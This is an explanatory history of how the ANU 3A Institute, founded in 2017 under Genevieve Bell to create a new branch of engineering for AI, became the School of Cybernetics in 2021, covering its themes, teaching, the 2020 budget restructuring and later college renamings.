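# How the 3A Institute became the ANU School of Cybernetics

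## What was the 3A Institute, and what was it meant to do?

The Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Innovation Institute (the 3A Institute, or 3Ai) was a small unit of the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. The university founded it in September 2017 with Data61, the data-science arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Its director was Genevieve Bell, a cultural anthropologist who had come from the chip maker Intel. Its mission was to create a new branch of engineering for bringing artificial intelligence (AI) safely into wide use. In 2021 the institute became the ANU School of Cybernetics.

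### A start-up inside a university

ANU groups its academic staff into colleges, its largest units. A dean heads each college, which contains schools that teach degrees and carry out research. According to the ANU College of Systems and Society, the university created this system in 2006 by combining its research schools, faculties and centres into seven colleges. The 3A Institute belonged to the College of Engineering and Computer Science (CECS), which had two large schools at its core, one for engineering and one for computer science.

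ANU called the 3A Institute its first innovation institute. The ANU School of Cybernetics describes these institutes as "structures adjacent to" the established programs, where staff could try new kinds of teaching and new ways to turn research into practical use. ANU's *Managing Change Proposal* (2020), a plan to restructure the college, describes them as "start-up like entities of finite lifetime". CECS soon had two more, the Cyber Institute from 2018 and the Software Innovation Institute from 2019, and ANU used the same model for space and for agricultural technology. Because the institutes had finite lifetimes, the university would eventually have to close the 3A Institute or give it a permanent form.

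The looseness was deliberate, but it made success harder to judge. ANU's *Strategic Research Initiatives Governance Framework*, a later document on its large research ventures, calls the model "deliberately agile" and says its purpose was to change the university's culture. It also concedes that several ventures, which it does not name, began without clear measures of success. Success would have been hard to measure at the 3A Institute anyway, because it was meant to create a profession, and it is not obvious what to count each year to track progress toward one.

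The institute was part of a 10-year plan to expand engineering and computer science at ANU, which the vice-chancellor, Brian Schmidt, announced on 8 August 2017. Research Professional News reported that Schmidt also wanted greater gender diversity among students and staff in both fields. Bell was to lead some of this growth through the institute, as OpenGov Asia reported in *ANU announces 10-year plan to develop Artificial Intelligence capabilities*, and Data61 promised "talent and resources" as founding partner. ANU's *Annual Report 2017* (2018) called the institute a joint venture between ANU and Data61.

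Bell had gone to school in Canberra, where her mother taught at ANU. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Genevieve Bell*, she joined CECS in February 2017 after 18 years in Silicon Valley, where she had built up Intel's social science and design research. She was the first of five entrepreneurial fellows Schmidt planned to hire. Putting an anthropologist in charge of an engineering project was deliberate. Schmidt said the problem needed sociology, economics, philosophy and public policy as much as computer science. Elanor Huntington, the dean of CECS, told Powell for *Engineering needs input from humanities* that the college had persuaded Bell to come home "to create the next engineering discipline".

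### The new branch of engineering

Bell explained her reasons in *Artificial Intelligence*, an interview on the Seriously Social podcast. When she returned from the United States, she thought that people lacked the skills, and even the questions, they needed to deal with what was coming. She decided to try to build an alternative rather than keep talking about the problem, and, with what she called hubris, set out to found a branch of engineering that would take AI "safely, sustainably and responsibly to scale".

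By scale Bell meant the spread of AI into large numbers of machines, where it makes imperfect decisions that affect people's lives. In *Why we need a cybernetic future* (2020), she set aside the prospect of a machine that outstrips humanity. The machines she had in mind are cyber-physical systems, such as self-driving cars, in which computers sense and act on the physical world. Bell liked more everyday examples, such as the lifts in some office towers that have no buttons inside. Passengers ask for a floor in the lobby, and software that has tracked how people use the building has already sent a lift to meet the eleven-thirty coffee crowd.

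According to Bell, the three adverbs came from the stone fish traps at Brewarrina in New South Wales. Aboriginal people built and tended these traps for thousands of years (archaeologists dispute how many), and photographs show them still in use in the 1910s. The builders knew the river and the fish, and they took enough to feed a gathering without depleting the fish. Bell saw the traps as a technical system that had lasted because it was safe, sustainable and responsible, and she wanted AI to be the same.

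Bell's argument for creating a new branch of engineering, rather than training existing engineers and lawyers better, was mostly historical. When the institute opened, she told The Canberra Times, for *Australian National University announces artificial intelligence expansion*, that she had studied earlier moments when the available tools were no longer enough, and that "this has been done before". Software engineering is perhaps the most familiar case. Programmable computers appeared in the 1940s, but people only began to treat making software as an engineering discipline, with its own methods and training, in the late 1960s, after programs had grown too large and too important for improvised methods.

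Bell's favourite parallel was the steam engine. Early steam engines sat at the top of mines and pumped water. Engineers took about a century to turn them into a railway, and they had to solve safety problems that the engine's inventor never faced. On UX Podcast's *Digital anthropology*, Bell added that British towns used to keep their own local time, which became dangerous once trains shared a track. The railway companies agreed on a common time, which the whole country eventually adopted. Bell doubted that the locomotive builder George Stephenson could have foreseen this, or should have had to. But somebody in the system might have, and the new engineers were meant to look for such effects.

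The analogy shows that new machines have sometimes produced new professions, but not that a university can create one deliberately or on a timetable. The Canberra Times gave the institute's timetable as five years. The institute was also unsure what it was creating. In 2017 Bell spoke of "a new applied science", and the first course in 2019 was still titled "Fundamentals of a New Applied Science I". By late 2019 "new branch of engineering" had replaced that phrase.

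Katherine Daniell, a professor at the institute, argued in *Building a new branch of engineering* (2020) that the new discipline could not grow out of any single existing one. She borrowed a comparison with food to explain how its parts should combine. In a salad the ingredients stay separate, in a soup some of them dissolve, and in a cake they change so completely that nobody can take them out again. The institute wanted its parts to combine as they do in a cake, but Daniell admitted that its teaching was closer to a salad or soup, and that the result might turn out to be "just another turn of system science".

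### Six themes and one car

The engineers' main tool was to be a set of questions. Three of them, about autonomy, agency and assurance, gave the institute its name. Its staff later added questions about interfaces, indicators and intent. The ANU School of Cybernetics still uses all six, and illustrates autonomy with a car that has to brake. To extend that example to the other five, suppose that a company wants to run driverless taxis in Canberra.

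*Autonomy* concerns whether a car should drive itself at all and, if so, whether it should do so on every street or only on the highway with a person ready to take over. It also covers what is lost when a machine takes over a human task. For example, drivers wave one another through at a blocked junction, and designers must decide what a self-driving car does instead. *Agency* concerns the limits on what the car may decide alone, such as whether it may cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room, or whether a person must approve changes to its driving that it learns from each trip. It also covers who can override the car: the passenger, the company or the police. *Assurance* concerns how people can know that the car is safe, and under which laws. A car tuned on Californian roads, for example, must also be safe around kangaroos at dusk in Canberra. When the institute was founded, Bell put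 risk, indemnity, privacy and trust under this heading.

The later themes look beyond the machine itself. A pedestrian at a crossing usually makes eye contact with the driver, so a driverless taxi needs another way to signal that it has seen her. Designing that signal is a question of *interfaces*. *Indicators* are the measures of success. Engineers have a reason to make the car hurry if the company counts trips per hour, and to make it wait if the company counts near misses. The choice of metric can thus quietly change what the system is for. That leads to *intent*, which the school lists last but calls in some ways the first theme. It covers why the taxis exist, whom they serve, and what power the people who commission them have over the people who must share the road.

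An ANU lecturer in the same college, who writes the blog Higher Education Whisperer (2019), attended Bell's launch lecture on 4 September 2017 and doubted that the three original questions were new. Machines have acted autonomously for decades, and some weapons for more than a century. Agency seemed to the lecturer to be another name for autonomy. Engineers have always had to ask the assurance question, whether a thing is safe, and the lecturer routinely put it to students of professional ethics.

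The individual questions are old, and the line between autonomy and agency is thin, but the institute's case rests on asking all six together. Bell complained of lawyers who regulate technology they don't understand, programmers who can't predict how machines will respond to their algorithms, and teams who put autonomous vehicles on the road without understanding the politics of transport. In the taxi company, the brake engineer, the lawyer and the marketing department each already deal with one of the six questions, while the new engineer would deal with all of them. It's unclear from the list alone whether one person can learn enough to answer the questions as well as ask them.

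### Sixteen students

The institute tried to find out by teaching. It had planned three years of case studies before offering a degree. At the beginning of 2018 Bell decided that this was too slow, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020), an article from the institute's time. That year the staff began recruiting students for an experimental master's program. They looked for people who could cope with uncertainty and work with others very different from themselves, and gave less weight than usual to academic credentials. Sixteen students started in February 2019, all on scholarships, with support from Microsoft, KPMG and Macquarie Bank.

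Classes ran until November. The students practised framing questions about cyber-physical systems and studied cases from industry. They also learned programming and enough about hardware and networks to build their own systems. Projects with outside partners followed in early 2020. The curriculum was an experiment, and staff changed it during the year in response to the students' video diaries, surveys and review workshops. Staff also tried out some of the material as short courses in large Australian companies. Alison Kershaw, one of the sixteen students, says in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Science belongs to everyone* that she was attracted by the chance to build a discipline rather than research an existing one.

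Half of the group wanted to go on to a doctorate, which surprised the staff. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *The 3Ai PhD sculpting a landscape of practice* (2020) records that five did so when the institute began offering a PhD in 2020. This is decent evidence that the students liked the program, but weaker evidence for a new profession, since a profession needs employers who want its members and those five had stayed at the institute. Bell seems to have been aware of this, since she wrote in *Reflecting on 2 years of the 3A Institute* (2019) that the staff were starting work on professional standards.

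The lecturer who writes the blog Higher Education Whisperer shared a common room with the sixteen, found them interesting, and thought that inventing a discipline while teaching it was rarely tried and even more rarely successful. The blog gives two precedents. Griffith University began teaching environmental studies in the 1970s, when its first chairman still had to work out what the field was, and it still teaches the subject. The Bauhaus, the German school of art and design, suffered from internal quarrels and outside pressure.

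### Why "cybernetics"?

The degree was called the Master of Applied Cybernetics, so the institute was using the word "cybernetics" before ANU had a school of that name. Cybernetics is the study of how systems steer themselves through feedback. To keep a self-driving car in its lane, for example, a camera measures the car's position, software compares it with the middle of the lane and turns the wheel, and the camera measures again. *What is applied cybernetics?*, written by a student at the institute and published by Cybernetic Forests, says the mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the term in the 1940s for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

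Such loops can also include people. If pedestrians learn that the car always stops for them, they may step out more often, so the car stops more often. This can change traffic in a way that nobody designed and that an engineer who studies only the car will miss.

When Bell launched the graduate program in late 2018, the new branch of engineering had no name. "We didn't know what to call it", she recalled a year later. She explained the word "cybernetics" most fully in the November 2020 essay. From 1946 to 1953, she wrote, mathematicians, anthropologists, psychologists and others met at the Macy conferences in New York to work out what cybernetics could be. In 1956 a narrower group met at Dartmouth College under a new name, "artificial intelligence", to make a machine that could simulate human intelligence. Bell thought that much was lost in the change, above all the habit of treating technology,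 people and ecology as one system and of asking critical questions about the world one was building. She wanted to recover that older approach for present-day engineers.

ANU had already proposed a School of Cybernetics when the essay appeared, so the essay may be partly an argument for the new school. But the interest in cybernetics was older than the proposal. In June 2020, four months before the proposal, Daniell had written about Wiener and the Macy conferences as one of several examples of a small mixed group whose members' values had shaped a whole field. She concluded that it matters who is in such groups.

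## Why did the university turn the institute into a school?

The planning documents for the change describe a restructuring to save money. On 15 October 2020, ANU proposed abolishing all seven schools and institutes in its College of Engineering and Computer Science, including the 3A Institute, and building three new schools from them. The college's *Change Implementation Plan* (2020) confirmed this on 11 November. The School of Cybernetics describes its origin as a promotion, saying that the 3A Institute "graduated" from innovation institute to school in 2021.

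The two accounts are compatible. The budget cut explains why the college reorganised in 2020, and the institute's success helps to explain why it became a separate school. But "graduated" also suggests that the institute had finished something, which the documents don't support.

### Reimagine and the shortfall

Before the pandemic, the college was growing. In December 2018 the ANU Council, the university's governing body, approved a 15-year, $350 million investment in it called Reimagine. About half the money was for buildings and half for hiring 100 more academics. The college argued that engineering and computing were increasingly important to Australia, and that ANU had underinvested in both. It already had two large schools, and it set up two more to grow under Reimagine, one for aerospace, mechanical and environmental engineering and one for design engineering. None of the four was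 a school of cybernetics. The college planned to invest most heavily from 2020 to 2023, spending $18 million to $22 million a year more than it earned.

Then Australia closed its borders because of the pandemic, and the number of international students at ANU fell below its 2017 level. The university had already expected to lose some income because it had decided in 2018 to limit its student numbers. The Canberra Times reported that the vice-chancellor, Brian Schmidt, later told staff that ANU had fared worse than other universities because it had chosen to take fewer students in 2020. ANU's *Recovery Plan* (2020), a consultation document of 16 September, forecast an operating deficit of $219 million for 2020 and, without further action, $192 million for 2021. The university decided to cut its spending by $103 million a year from 2021, which meant losing 215 positions on top of about 250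 voluntary departures.

The college's share of this was an allocation of $53.3 million for 2021. It had budgeted to spend $61.6 million in 2020, so it had to find about $8.2 million. Measured against Reimagine, the shortfall was larger and grew each year:

| College spending ($ million) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned under Reimagine | 66.8 | 76.2 | 83.5 |
| Expected after the cut | 53.4 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
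| Gap | 13.4 | 22.8 | 30.1 |

The gaps for 2022 and 2023 are less certain than the first, because ANU had not yet set the college's allocation for those years and the table holds it flat. The college's 2021 allocation was still about a fifth higher than the $44.4 million it spent in 2019, so what it lost was mostly growth that it had planned and begun to staff. For example, its central administration had expanded through 2019 to serve the larger college it expected to become.

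The college also had reason to worry about its income. It had run surpluses from 2017 to 2019 largely because computer science enrolled students faster than it hired people to teach them. International enrolments in computer science rose from the equivalent of 508 full-time students in 2016 to 1,335 in 2019. In 2020 the intake of new students fell by 38%. The university expected the total teaching load in computer science to drop from about 1,603 full-time students in 2020 to 1,162 in 2023. (The plan gives the decline as 38%, but the figures work out at 27.5%.) The engineering school had been in financial trouble since 2017, before the pandemic, with falling student numbers and rising costs.

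### Seven units become three

In July 2020 Schmidt and the dean, Elanor Huntington, asked four outsiders how to save what they could of Reimagine. The four were David Thodey, the chair of CSIRO and a former head of the telephone company Telstra; Christopher Pigram, a former head of Geoscience Australia; Jane den Hollander, a former vice-chancellor of Deakin University; and Tanya Monro, Australia's Chief Defence Scientist. They advised the college to make radical rather than incremental changes, choose a few areas in which it could be unique, and keep much tighter control over what it got for its money.

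This advice carries less weight than the names suggest. The panel's terms of reference already included the expectation that staff numbers would stay flat or fall, and the possibility of "major reforms" to the college's structure. ANU published only a summary of the advice, which mentions neither cybernetics nor the 3A Institute. Thodey's organisation, CSIRO, had helped to found the institute through Data61, but neither document shows that he or the panel argued for it.

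According to the college, the panel favoured organising work into activity clusters, defined areas in which the same group teaches, does research and works with outside partners. The college chose 12 clusters and divided them among new schools of Computing, Engineering and Cybernetics. It expected fewer, larger units to share support staff and concentrate money where it would have the most effect.

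The cut from seven units to three was less drastic than it sounds. Of the four research schools the college abolished, the one for design engineering had no staff, and the one for aerospace, mechanical and environmental engineering had no director or income. The other three units were the innovation institutes. The college planned to "encapsulate" two of them, the 3A Institute and the Software Innovation Institute, in the new schools "to preserve their hard-won capabilities" and spread their habits of innovation.

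The 3A Institute became one of three clusters in the School of Cybernetics, alongside two new ones called Systems and Design. It kept its name but was no longer a separate unit of the college. Genevieve Bell's new title was to be "Director, Cybernetics and 3Ai Institute".

### Why the 3A Institute did best

The Cyber Institute, which worked on cyber security, was the first of the three institutes that ANU wound down. ANU concluded that the institute's actual and projected income could not cover its costs, and made it a "virtual institute" in July 2020, three months before proposing the new schools. The institute received no cluster in those schools.

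The Software Innovation Institute had a better record, but it had opened only in 2019, with a plan to train software engineers the way a teaching hospital trains doctors. ANU credited it with numerous research contracts and a strong contribution to teaching, and described it as "early in its journey". The institute became a cluster in the School of Computing, and its director's post became a senior academic position in mechatronics in the School of Engineering.

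ANU described the 3A Institute as being in a "second stage start-up phase". It noted that the institute had built a reputation and was beginning to attract research money from outside the main national grant schemes, and that its courses drew strong interest and served the university's diversity goals. Microsoft and the Menzies Foundation were also helping to pay for its short courses.

These are ANU's assessments of its own units, and the comparison includes no figures for what the 3A Institute earned or cost. Schmidt had asked the dean and the college's directors, presumably including Bell, to revise Reimagine. The institute's assessors may therefore have had a stake in its survival, although the directors of competing units had stakes of their own.

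The college's allocation also limited its choice, because it came with an expectation that the college would keep investing in Reimagine's goals and in the innovation institutes. When staff asked why some fields were growing and others closing, the college quoted the October version of the Recovery Plan, which linked its 2021 money to "developing future disciplines", and the 3A Institute was trying to found one. ANU (2020) also told staff, in its answers to common questions, that it would keep investing in short courses and emerging academic areas, both of which the institute could offer. Still, the commitment to innovation institutes did not save the Cyber Institute, so costs and results must have counted too. The college said it had picked activities with a realistic path to critical mass and had not ranked fields by importance.

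All this helps explain why the institute survived, but not why it became the core of a school when the Software Innovation Institute became one cluster among several in Computing. Neither document gives a reason. My best guess is teaching. The 3A Institute was the only one of the three with its own degrees, a master's and a PhD, so it already did much of what a school does. Student fees are very unlikely to have been the attraction, because the whole first master's class was on scholarships. The college may also have wanted somewhere to put Systems and Design, which did not obviously belong in either of the other schools.

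The school's word "graduated" is partly apt, because the institute could not stay temporary for ever and ANU made it permanent rather than closing it. But neither document mentions a test that the institute had passed. The college wrote that the new cluster would "complete the mission to establish a new branch of engineering", so it considered the mission unfinished. Bell's project was supposed to take five years, and the institute had existed for little more than three. ANU might have made it a school later even without the pandemic, but neither document mentions an earlier plan to do so.

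### Who moved and who lost a post

The change was easier for the institute's staff than for their colleagues. The final plan moved eight of the institute's permanent positions directly into the School of Cybernetics. Six were academic, including two vacant lectureships, and two were administrative or support positions. Staff on fixed-term contracts also moved and kept their jobs until their contracts ended.

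Many permanent academics in Computing and Engineering could move into the new structure only if more than half of their work fell under the national research codes that the college had assigned to a cluster, and if that cluster had a position at their level. If too many people qualified, they had to compete. The college also withdrew from materials engineering, which left three externally funded fellows without a place in the new structure, although it later agreed to reconsider one of them. It planned to end several programs, including the Bachelor of Software Engineering, while the Master of Applied Cybernetics continued.

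The college planned to abolish up to 11 continuing academic posts, six in Computing and five in Engineering. Six of the 11 were full professorships. Cybernetics lost none and gained two full professorships, one to lead Systems and one to lead Design, and a senior post to help set up the school. The college also planned to abolish up to five continuing professional posts.

The schools shared a limited budget. When the college agreed to add positions in electrical engineering, it acknowledged that they came "at the expense of other activities", and the same must have been true of the new posts in Cybernetics. But it would be too simple to conclude that the other schools paid for Cybernetics, because the 3A Institute had only four permanent academics and so little to cut, and the documents don't match the new professorships to particular abolished ones.

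Under the October proposal, the whole college would lose a net 21 positions. Seventeen people had already left voluntarily, up to 19 more positions would go, and the college expected to recruit for 15 in its new areas of focus.

### What staff and the union said

Huntington presented the proposal to 187 staff at a meeting on 15 October 2020. The college held eight more forums and took comments until 30 October. It received 97 submissions, including 81 from staff, two from students and one from the National Tertiary Education Union (NTEU). It kept the submissions private to protect the people who wrote them, so the only public account of the objections is the college's own summary.

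According to that summary, staff questioned whether the consultation was genuine and asked for more financial data. They also disputed the choice of clusters and the use of research codes to sort people into them. Others worried about diversity and about the workload of the remaining administrative staff. Some welcomed the simpler structure and the names of the new schools. The summary contains no objection specifically to Cybernetics, though some of the complaints about the choice of clusters could have been about it.

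The college replied that nothing had been final and that it had designed the new structure "from a blank sheet of paper" instead of sharing out cuts and then merging what was left. It made some real concessions:

- It reduced the number of continuing academic posts to be abolished from 14 to 11.
- It added senior positions in electrical engineering, where staff had warned that losses would leave the group too small to sustain itself.
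- It widened the research codes that counted towards one computing cluster, and it specified that the expert panels for doubtful transfers, which the October proposal had already promised, would each include at least two professors from outside ANU.
- It gave administrative staff until the end of March 2021 to adjust to their new arrangements.

The consultation may have saved some people's jobs, but it had little effect on the design. The choice of clusters stayed "largely unchanged", and so did the three schools. Staff could comment on the final plan from 11 to 13 November, and the college began to carry it out the following week.

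Public criticism focused on the cuts across the university. In September 2020, Twyford's *NTEU and Students Respond to Job Cuts* reported that the union and the student association had both condemned the loss of 465 jobs (the 250 voluntary departures plus the 215 further positions) and urged students to resist it. The following year, the student newspaper Woroni surveyed the cuts in each college. The College of Science had lost 75 people through voluntary separations, and the School of Art and Design had closed its furniture and jewellery workshops. Simon Copland, who spoke for the NTEU at ANU, accused the university of "appalling cuts to staff and courses which maximise profit and prestige". The union also complained of a lack of genuine consultation.

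Woroni reported that the engineering and computing college lost 11 academic posts and five professional ones. It took its figures from the university's recovery plans, and the college's plan gave both numbers as upper limits, so they are weak evidence of how many people eventually lost their jobs.

### When did the school begin?

ANU's pages give different dates for the school's founding. The ANU College of Systems and Society lists the three-school restructuring under 2020, the year of the decision. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *What is cybernetics?* dates the school's establishment to January 2021. The ceremonial launch was on 29 November 2022, when the university's chancellor, Julie Bishop, and Bell also opened the school's refurbished building (ANU School of Cybernetics, *Launching Cybernetics at ANU*, 2022).

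January 2021 is the best date for the school's start. The college confirmed the plan on 11 November 2020, scheduled staff to begin moving in the week of 11 January 2021, and expected to finish by 31 March.

The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2022* (2022), a review of that year, also calls it the first new school at ANU in more than 30 years. This appears to conflict with the planning documents. The same restructuring created the schools of Computing and Engineering, and the college had founded its aerospace, mechanical and environmental engineering school a year earlier. The claim makes more sense if it means the first school in a field new to ANU's schools, but even then the short-lived design engineering school is an exception.

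## Where did the school stand in the college, and why was the college renamed?

From January 2021 the college had schools of computing, engineering and cybernetics. They had the same formal rank, but Cybernetics had far fewer permanent academics than the other two. In October 2022 the college renamed itself the College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics (CECC), a name it kept for a little over two years. The official reason was that the new name better reflected the college's disciplines, which is true but doesn't explain the timing.

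### Equal rank, unequal size

Each school had its own director and its own activity clusters. The college dropped the word "research" from the schools' names, since it wanted them to be "explicitly more than" research schools, with teaching and outside partnerships as part of the job. The ANU College of Engineering and Computer Science planned them as follows:

| School | Activity clusters | Continuing academic positions |
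|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Aerospace, Electrical, Environmental, Mechatronics | 19 |
| Computing | Computing Foundations, Computational Science, Data Science and Analytics, Intelligent Systems, Software Innovation | 15 |
| Cybernetics | 3A Institute, Systems, Design | 8 |

The table shows only the 42 permanent academic posts planned across the schools, some of them still vacant. The final plan also moved 156 other academic positions into the new structure, but it doesn't divide them by school. Of these, 118 were fixed-term, 22 were tenure-track or similar, and 16 depended on particular sources of funding. The table therefore doesn't show how many people worked in each school.

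Other figures also show that Cybernetics was much smaller than Computing. Computing was to have a budget of $19 million in 2021, more than a third of the college's allocation. The university expected computer science to teach the equivalent of about 1,200 full-time students in 2022, while 14 new master's students joined the ANU School of Cybernetics in February of that year. The comparison is rough because the computer science figure covers every year of study and the Cybernetics figure covers a single intake.

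### Who would work on AI?

The college did not divide the work by having Computing build AI and Cybernetics consider its ethics.

The Intelligent Systems cluster in Computing was to use machine learning, computer vision and language processing to build systems that perceive their surroundings, plan and act. It was also to work with the rest of the university on bringing human and social values into AI systems, including ethics and safety. The cluster had six continuing academic positions, nearly as many as the whole School of Cybernetics.

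The 3A Institute's cluster in Cybernetics worked on the design and management of AI-enabled cyber-physical systems throughout their life cycle. The college contrasted this work with the public conversation about "AI and ethics". It thought people increasingly saw a need for something more practical, the skills to run such systems well.

For the driverless taxis in Canberra, Intelligent Systems would develop the software that recognises a pedestrian and plans a stop, and might study how much risk the software should take on the pedestrian's behalf. Cybernetics would study how to run the fleet for 10 years, including who approves software updates and what happens when a new tram line changes the traffic. Engineering would also contribute, because its Mechatronics cluster covered the control of autonomous systems and safety-critical monitoring.

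The division is sensible, but many real problems would involve both schools. If the taxis kept stopping too late for cyclists, the fault might lie in the vision software, or in a trips-per-hour target that led engineers to tune the software badly. Neither school could be sure of finding the cause on its own, so the arrangement depended on them working together.

The college planned for this. It wrote that the clusters were not meant to be "independent silos", and it proposed several links between the schools:

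- All three schools would help develop and teach courses in AI and machine learning.
- The Design cluster in Cybernetics would start by working with Environmental Engineering, including on a studio for Indigenous environmental engineering. Other parts of the college could then adopt its studio teaching.
- The Systems cluster, also in Cybernetics, would refine a set of existing programs to span the college.
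- Mechatronics would draw on all three schools to support student teams in international design competitions.

These were intentions, in descriptions that the college itself called sketches, and they came without budgets or dates.

At least one early link between Computing and Cybernetics came from a staff member moving between the schools. In the May 2021 post *Moving to the School of Cybernetics*, Swift (2021), a computer scientist and musician, announced a move from Computing to Cybernetics that July. Swift promised to keep supervising current students and expected a creative computing course for school students to continue. Other lecturers would take over two Computing courses, and Swift would no longer take on a third, in computer graphics.

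### Why did "Cybernetics" enter the college's name?

The college's official history, ANU's *Australia's national university*, dates the new name to October 2022 and explains it only as a change "to better reflect the diversity of our disciplines". An organisational chart from December 2022, in ANU's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), already uses it. Some texts also use it when describing earlier years, including Swift's post and the university's later statement that Bell joined CECC in 2017. People most likely wrote or updated these texts after the renaming, because advertisements and news items still used the old name well into 2022.

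The official reason makes sense, because the old name, Engineering and Computer Science, left out one of the three schools and the new one listed them all. But the schools had existed since January 2021, so it doesn't explain why the college waited nearly two years to change the name. It also doesn't explain why the college chose a list over a broader term that covered everything, when the list gave Cybernetics equal billing even though it had fewer than a fifth of the permanent academic posts.

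The dean had changed by October 2022. CSIRO (2021) announced on 15 September 2021 that Elanor Huntington, the dean who had led the restructuring, was joining its executive team. ANU advertised for a successor, and applications closed on 4 March 2022, according to Fisher Leadership's *Dean, ANU College of Engineering and Computer Science*. Nick Birbilis, the former deputy dean, was interim dean in mid-2022, but Campus Morning Mail's *Appointments, achievements* reported that he would go to Deakin University in September.

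Genevieve Bell became the next interim dean while still director of the School of Cybernetics. When ANU later announced her appointment as vice-chancellor, it said she had served as interim dean in 2022 at Brian Schmidt's request, but gave no starting date. She probably took over in September, when Birbilis left. She certainly held both posts by the end of November, when How interviewed her at the school's launch for *Cybernetics and the future of policy*.

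The college probably added cybernetics, Bell's own field, to its name within weeks of her becoming interim dean. The timing is thin evidence that the name was her idea, because large organisations rarely rename themselves in a few weeks, and work on the change may well have begun under Birbilis.

It is unclear who proposed the name or who approved it. The ANU Council probably had to agree, since the university treated its next change to a college's name, in 2024, as a matter for Council. But Bishop (2022) doesn't mention a new name in the *Council News* summary of the Council's 29 July meeting, or in the summary of its 7 October meeting. Both summaries are short and refer to other business only in general terms, so the Council could have approved the name at either meeting.

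### The official launch

The school officially launched on 29 November 2022, nearly two years after it began work and about a month after the college took its new name. Bell opened the school as both its director and the interim dean of the college, whose name now included "Cybernetics".

More than 200 people came to the ceremony in the refurbished Birch Building, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics. Wally Bell, a Ngunnawal traditional custodian, cut the ribbon with the director and the chancellor, Julie Bishop. The next day's program included a workshop on stories about AI, a discussion with the Australasian Dance Collective about dancing with drones, and a live recording of a national radio program. The school also helped start a professional network for people who use cybernetics in their work.

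The renovation explains at most part of the long wait, since master's students were already showing their projects in the building in June 2022, when it won the top prize at Canberra's architecture awards. The school had also tied the launch to an exhibition, which it was still planning in September. *Australian Cybernetic: a point through time* ran for 15 days and showed more than 100 works made since the early 1960s. Some came from *Cybernetic Serendipity*, a 1968 exhibition in London of art made with and through computers, and others from a similar exhibition in Canberra in 1975. Nearly a thousand people attended the exhibition and the events around it.

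The exhibition presented the school as part of a tradition much older than the 3A Institute. This was a reasonable way to introduce the public to the unfamiliar word "cybernetics", but public interest in computer art doesn't show that there is demand for a new kind of engineer.

### From three schools to six units

Bell became vice-chancellor on 1 January 2024. According to ANU, Professor Katherine Daniell became director of the school on 25 March for a two-year term. ANU's *CECC strategic intent 2024* (2024), the college's strategy for that year, still listed the three schools side by side, each with its own purpose.

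By then the university was again short of money. It had planned for a deficit of about $60 million in 2024 and now expected about $202 million. It set out to cut its annual costs by $250 million, and on 3 October 2024 Bell presented a reorganisation to 7,460 people, in what the university called its largest staff meeting ever. ANU would abolish its College of Health and Medicine, leaving six colleges instead of seven. The engineering and computing college would become the College of Systems and Society and receive three units from the College of Science: the Fenner School of Environment and Society, the Mathematical Sciences Institute, and the Australian National Centre for the Public Awareness of Science.

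In its plan for the change, ANU (2024) argued that the new college would reflect the importance of "systems-based approaches" to global problems. It also expected closer collaboration, better administrative support and greater financial sustainability. The financial argument is the weakest for this college, because the university described the move as a "lift and shift" that would not change the incoming units' staff or internal structures, and did not estimate what their move would save. Any savings would have to come later, for example from shared administration.

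The university received 257 submissions, about 70% of them on the proposal itself. Many concerned the name "Systems and Society". Critics said it did not clearly represent engineering or computing and might mean little to prospective students. Some people wanted mathematics in the title. Others liked the name because it was forward-looking and accommodated the new arrivals. Submissions also differed on the Fenner School, which a few people thought belonged with law and public policy.

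The university's summary contains no complaint about dropping the word "cybernetics". The two alternatives it quotes, "Technology, Systems and Society" and "Engineering, Computing, and Society", also left it out. Individual submissions are private, so someone may have objected, but evidently fewer people publicly defended "cybernetics" than "engineering" and "computing".

In November 2024 the university gave way and changed the proposed name to "Technology, Systems and Society", subject to the Council's approval. But the college created in January 2025 was called Systems and Society after all. The reason is unclear. ANU's *Council News* (2024), a summary of the Council's meeting on 6 December, doesn't mention the name. Papers that ANU (2025) later released show that the university had asked the Council to endorse "Systems and Society" after a presentation by Bell on 23 September, 10 days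 before the proposal went to all staff. The Council may have kept to that earlier name.

As vice-chancellor, Bell proposed removing "Cybernetics" from the college's name, which is slight evidence against the idea that she had put it there out of attachment to the word. The new name also kept much of the idea behind cybernetics. At the 2022 launch, Bell told How that the systems worth studying always include "the human, the ecological, and the technical". ANU's *Statement of identity and ways of working* (2025) gave the new college a similar purpose, to bring about change across "technological, societal and natural systems". The new name dropped engineering and computing, the college's two largest founding fields, and described the whole college in terms close to the thinking of its smallest school.

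The school moved with the college and remained a separate unit, including after Bell resigned as vice-chancellor on 11 September 2025 following months of calls for her to go (Region, 2025). ANU later appointed Aaron Quigley, a researcher in human–computer interaction, as dean of the college from January 2026. In mid-2026 ANU still listed the School of Cybernetics as one of the college's six schools and centres, alongside Computing, Engineering and the three units that came from the College of Science.

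## How did the aims change, and what has the school done with them?

The 3A Institute wanted to create a new branch of engineering for AI. The School of Cybernetics still wants technology to be safe, sustainable and responsible, but it says less about founding a profession. It also studies many kinds of systems, including some without computers. Since 2021 the school has run a small master's degree and taught short courses. It celebrated its first two PhD graduates in early 2026. Critics argued in 2025 that it had achieved too little for a school with so many staff.

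### From a branch of engineering to an approach

The college's 2020 plan falls between the institute's aims and the school's:

| | Main aim | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3A Institute, from 2017 | Create a new branch of engineering | AI in cyber-physical systems |
| College's plan, 2020 | Finish creating that branch, teach systems thinking and build up design | Technology at scale, and complexity in industry and government |
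| School of Cybernetics, from 2021 | Use cybernetics to shape how people design, adopt and regulate technology | Systems of people, technology and the environment |

The ANU School of Cybernetics kept the institute's three adverbs and six themes. It writes that its goal "remains" to help shape the future safely, sustainably and responsibly, and that the institute's work led it to cybernetics as the way to do this.

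The subject grew wider. The ANU School of Cybernetics defines cybernetics as the science of control and communication in complex systems, with examples ranging from computers and the human body to governments and cultures. The school says engineers can help people "navigate the future of these technology systems", but only if they also draw on fields such as law, psychology and anthropology. Cybernetics is meant to bring these fields together throughout a system's life, from design to shutdown.

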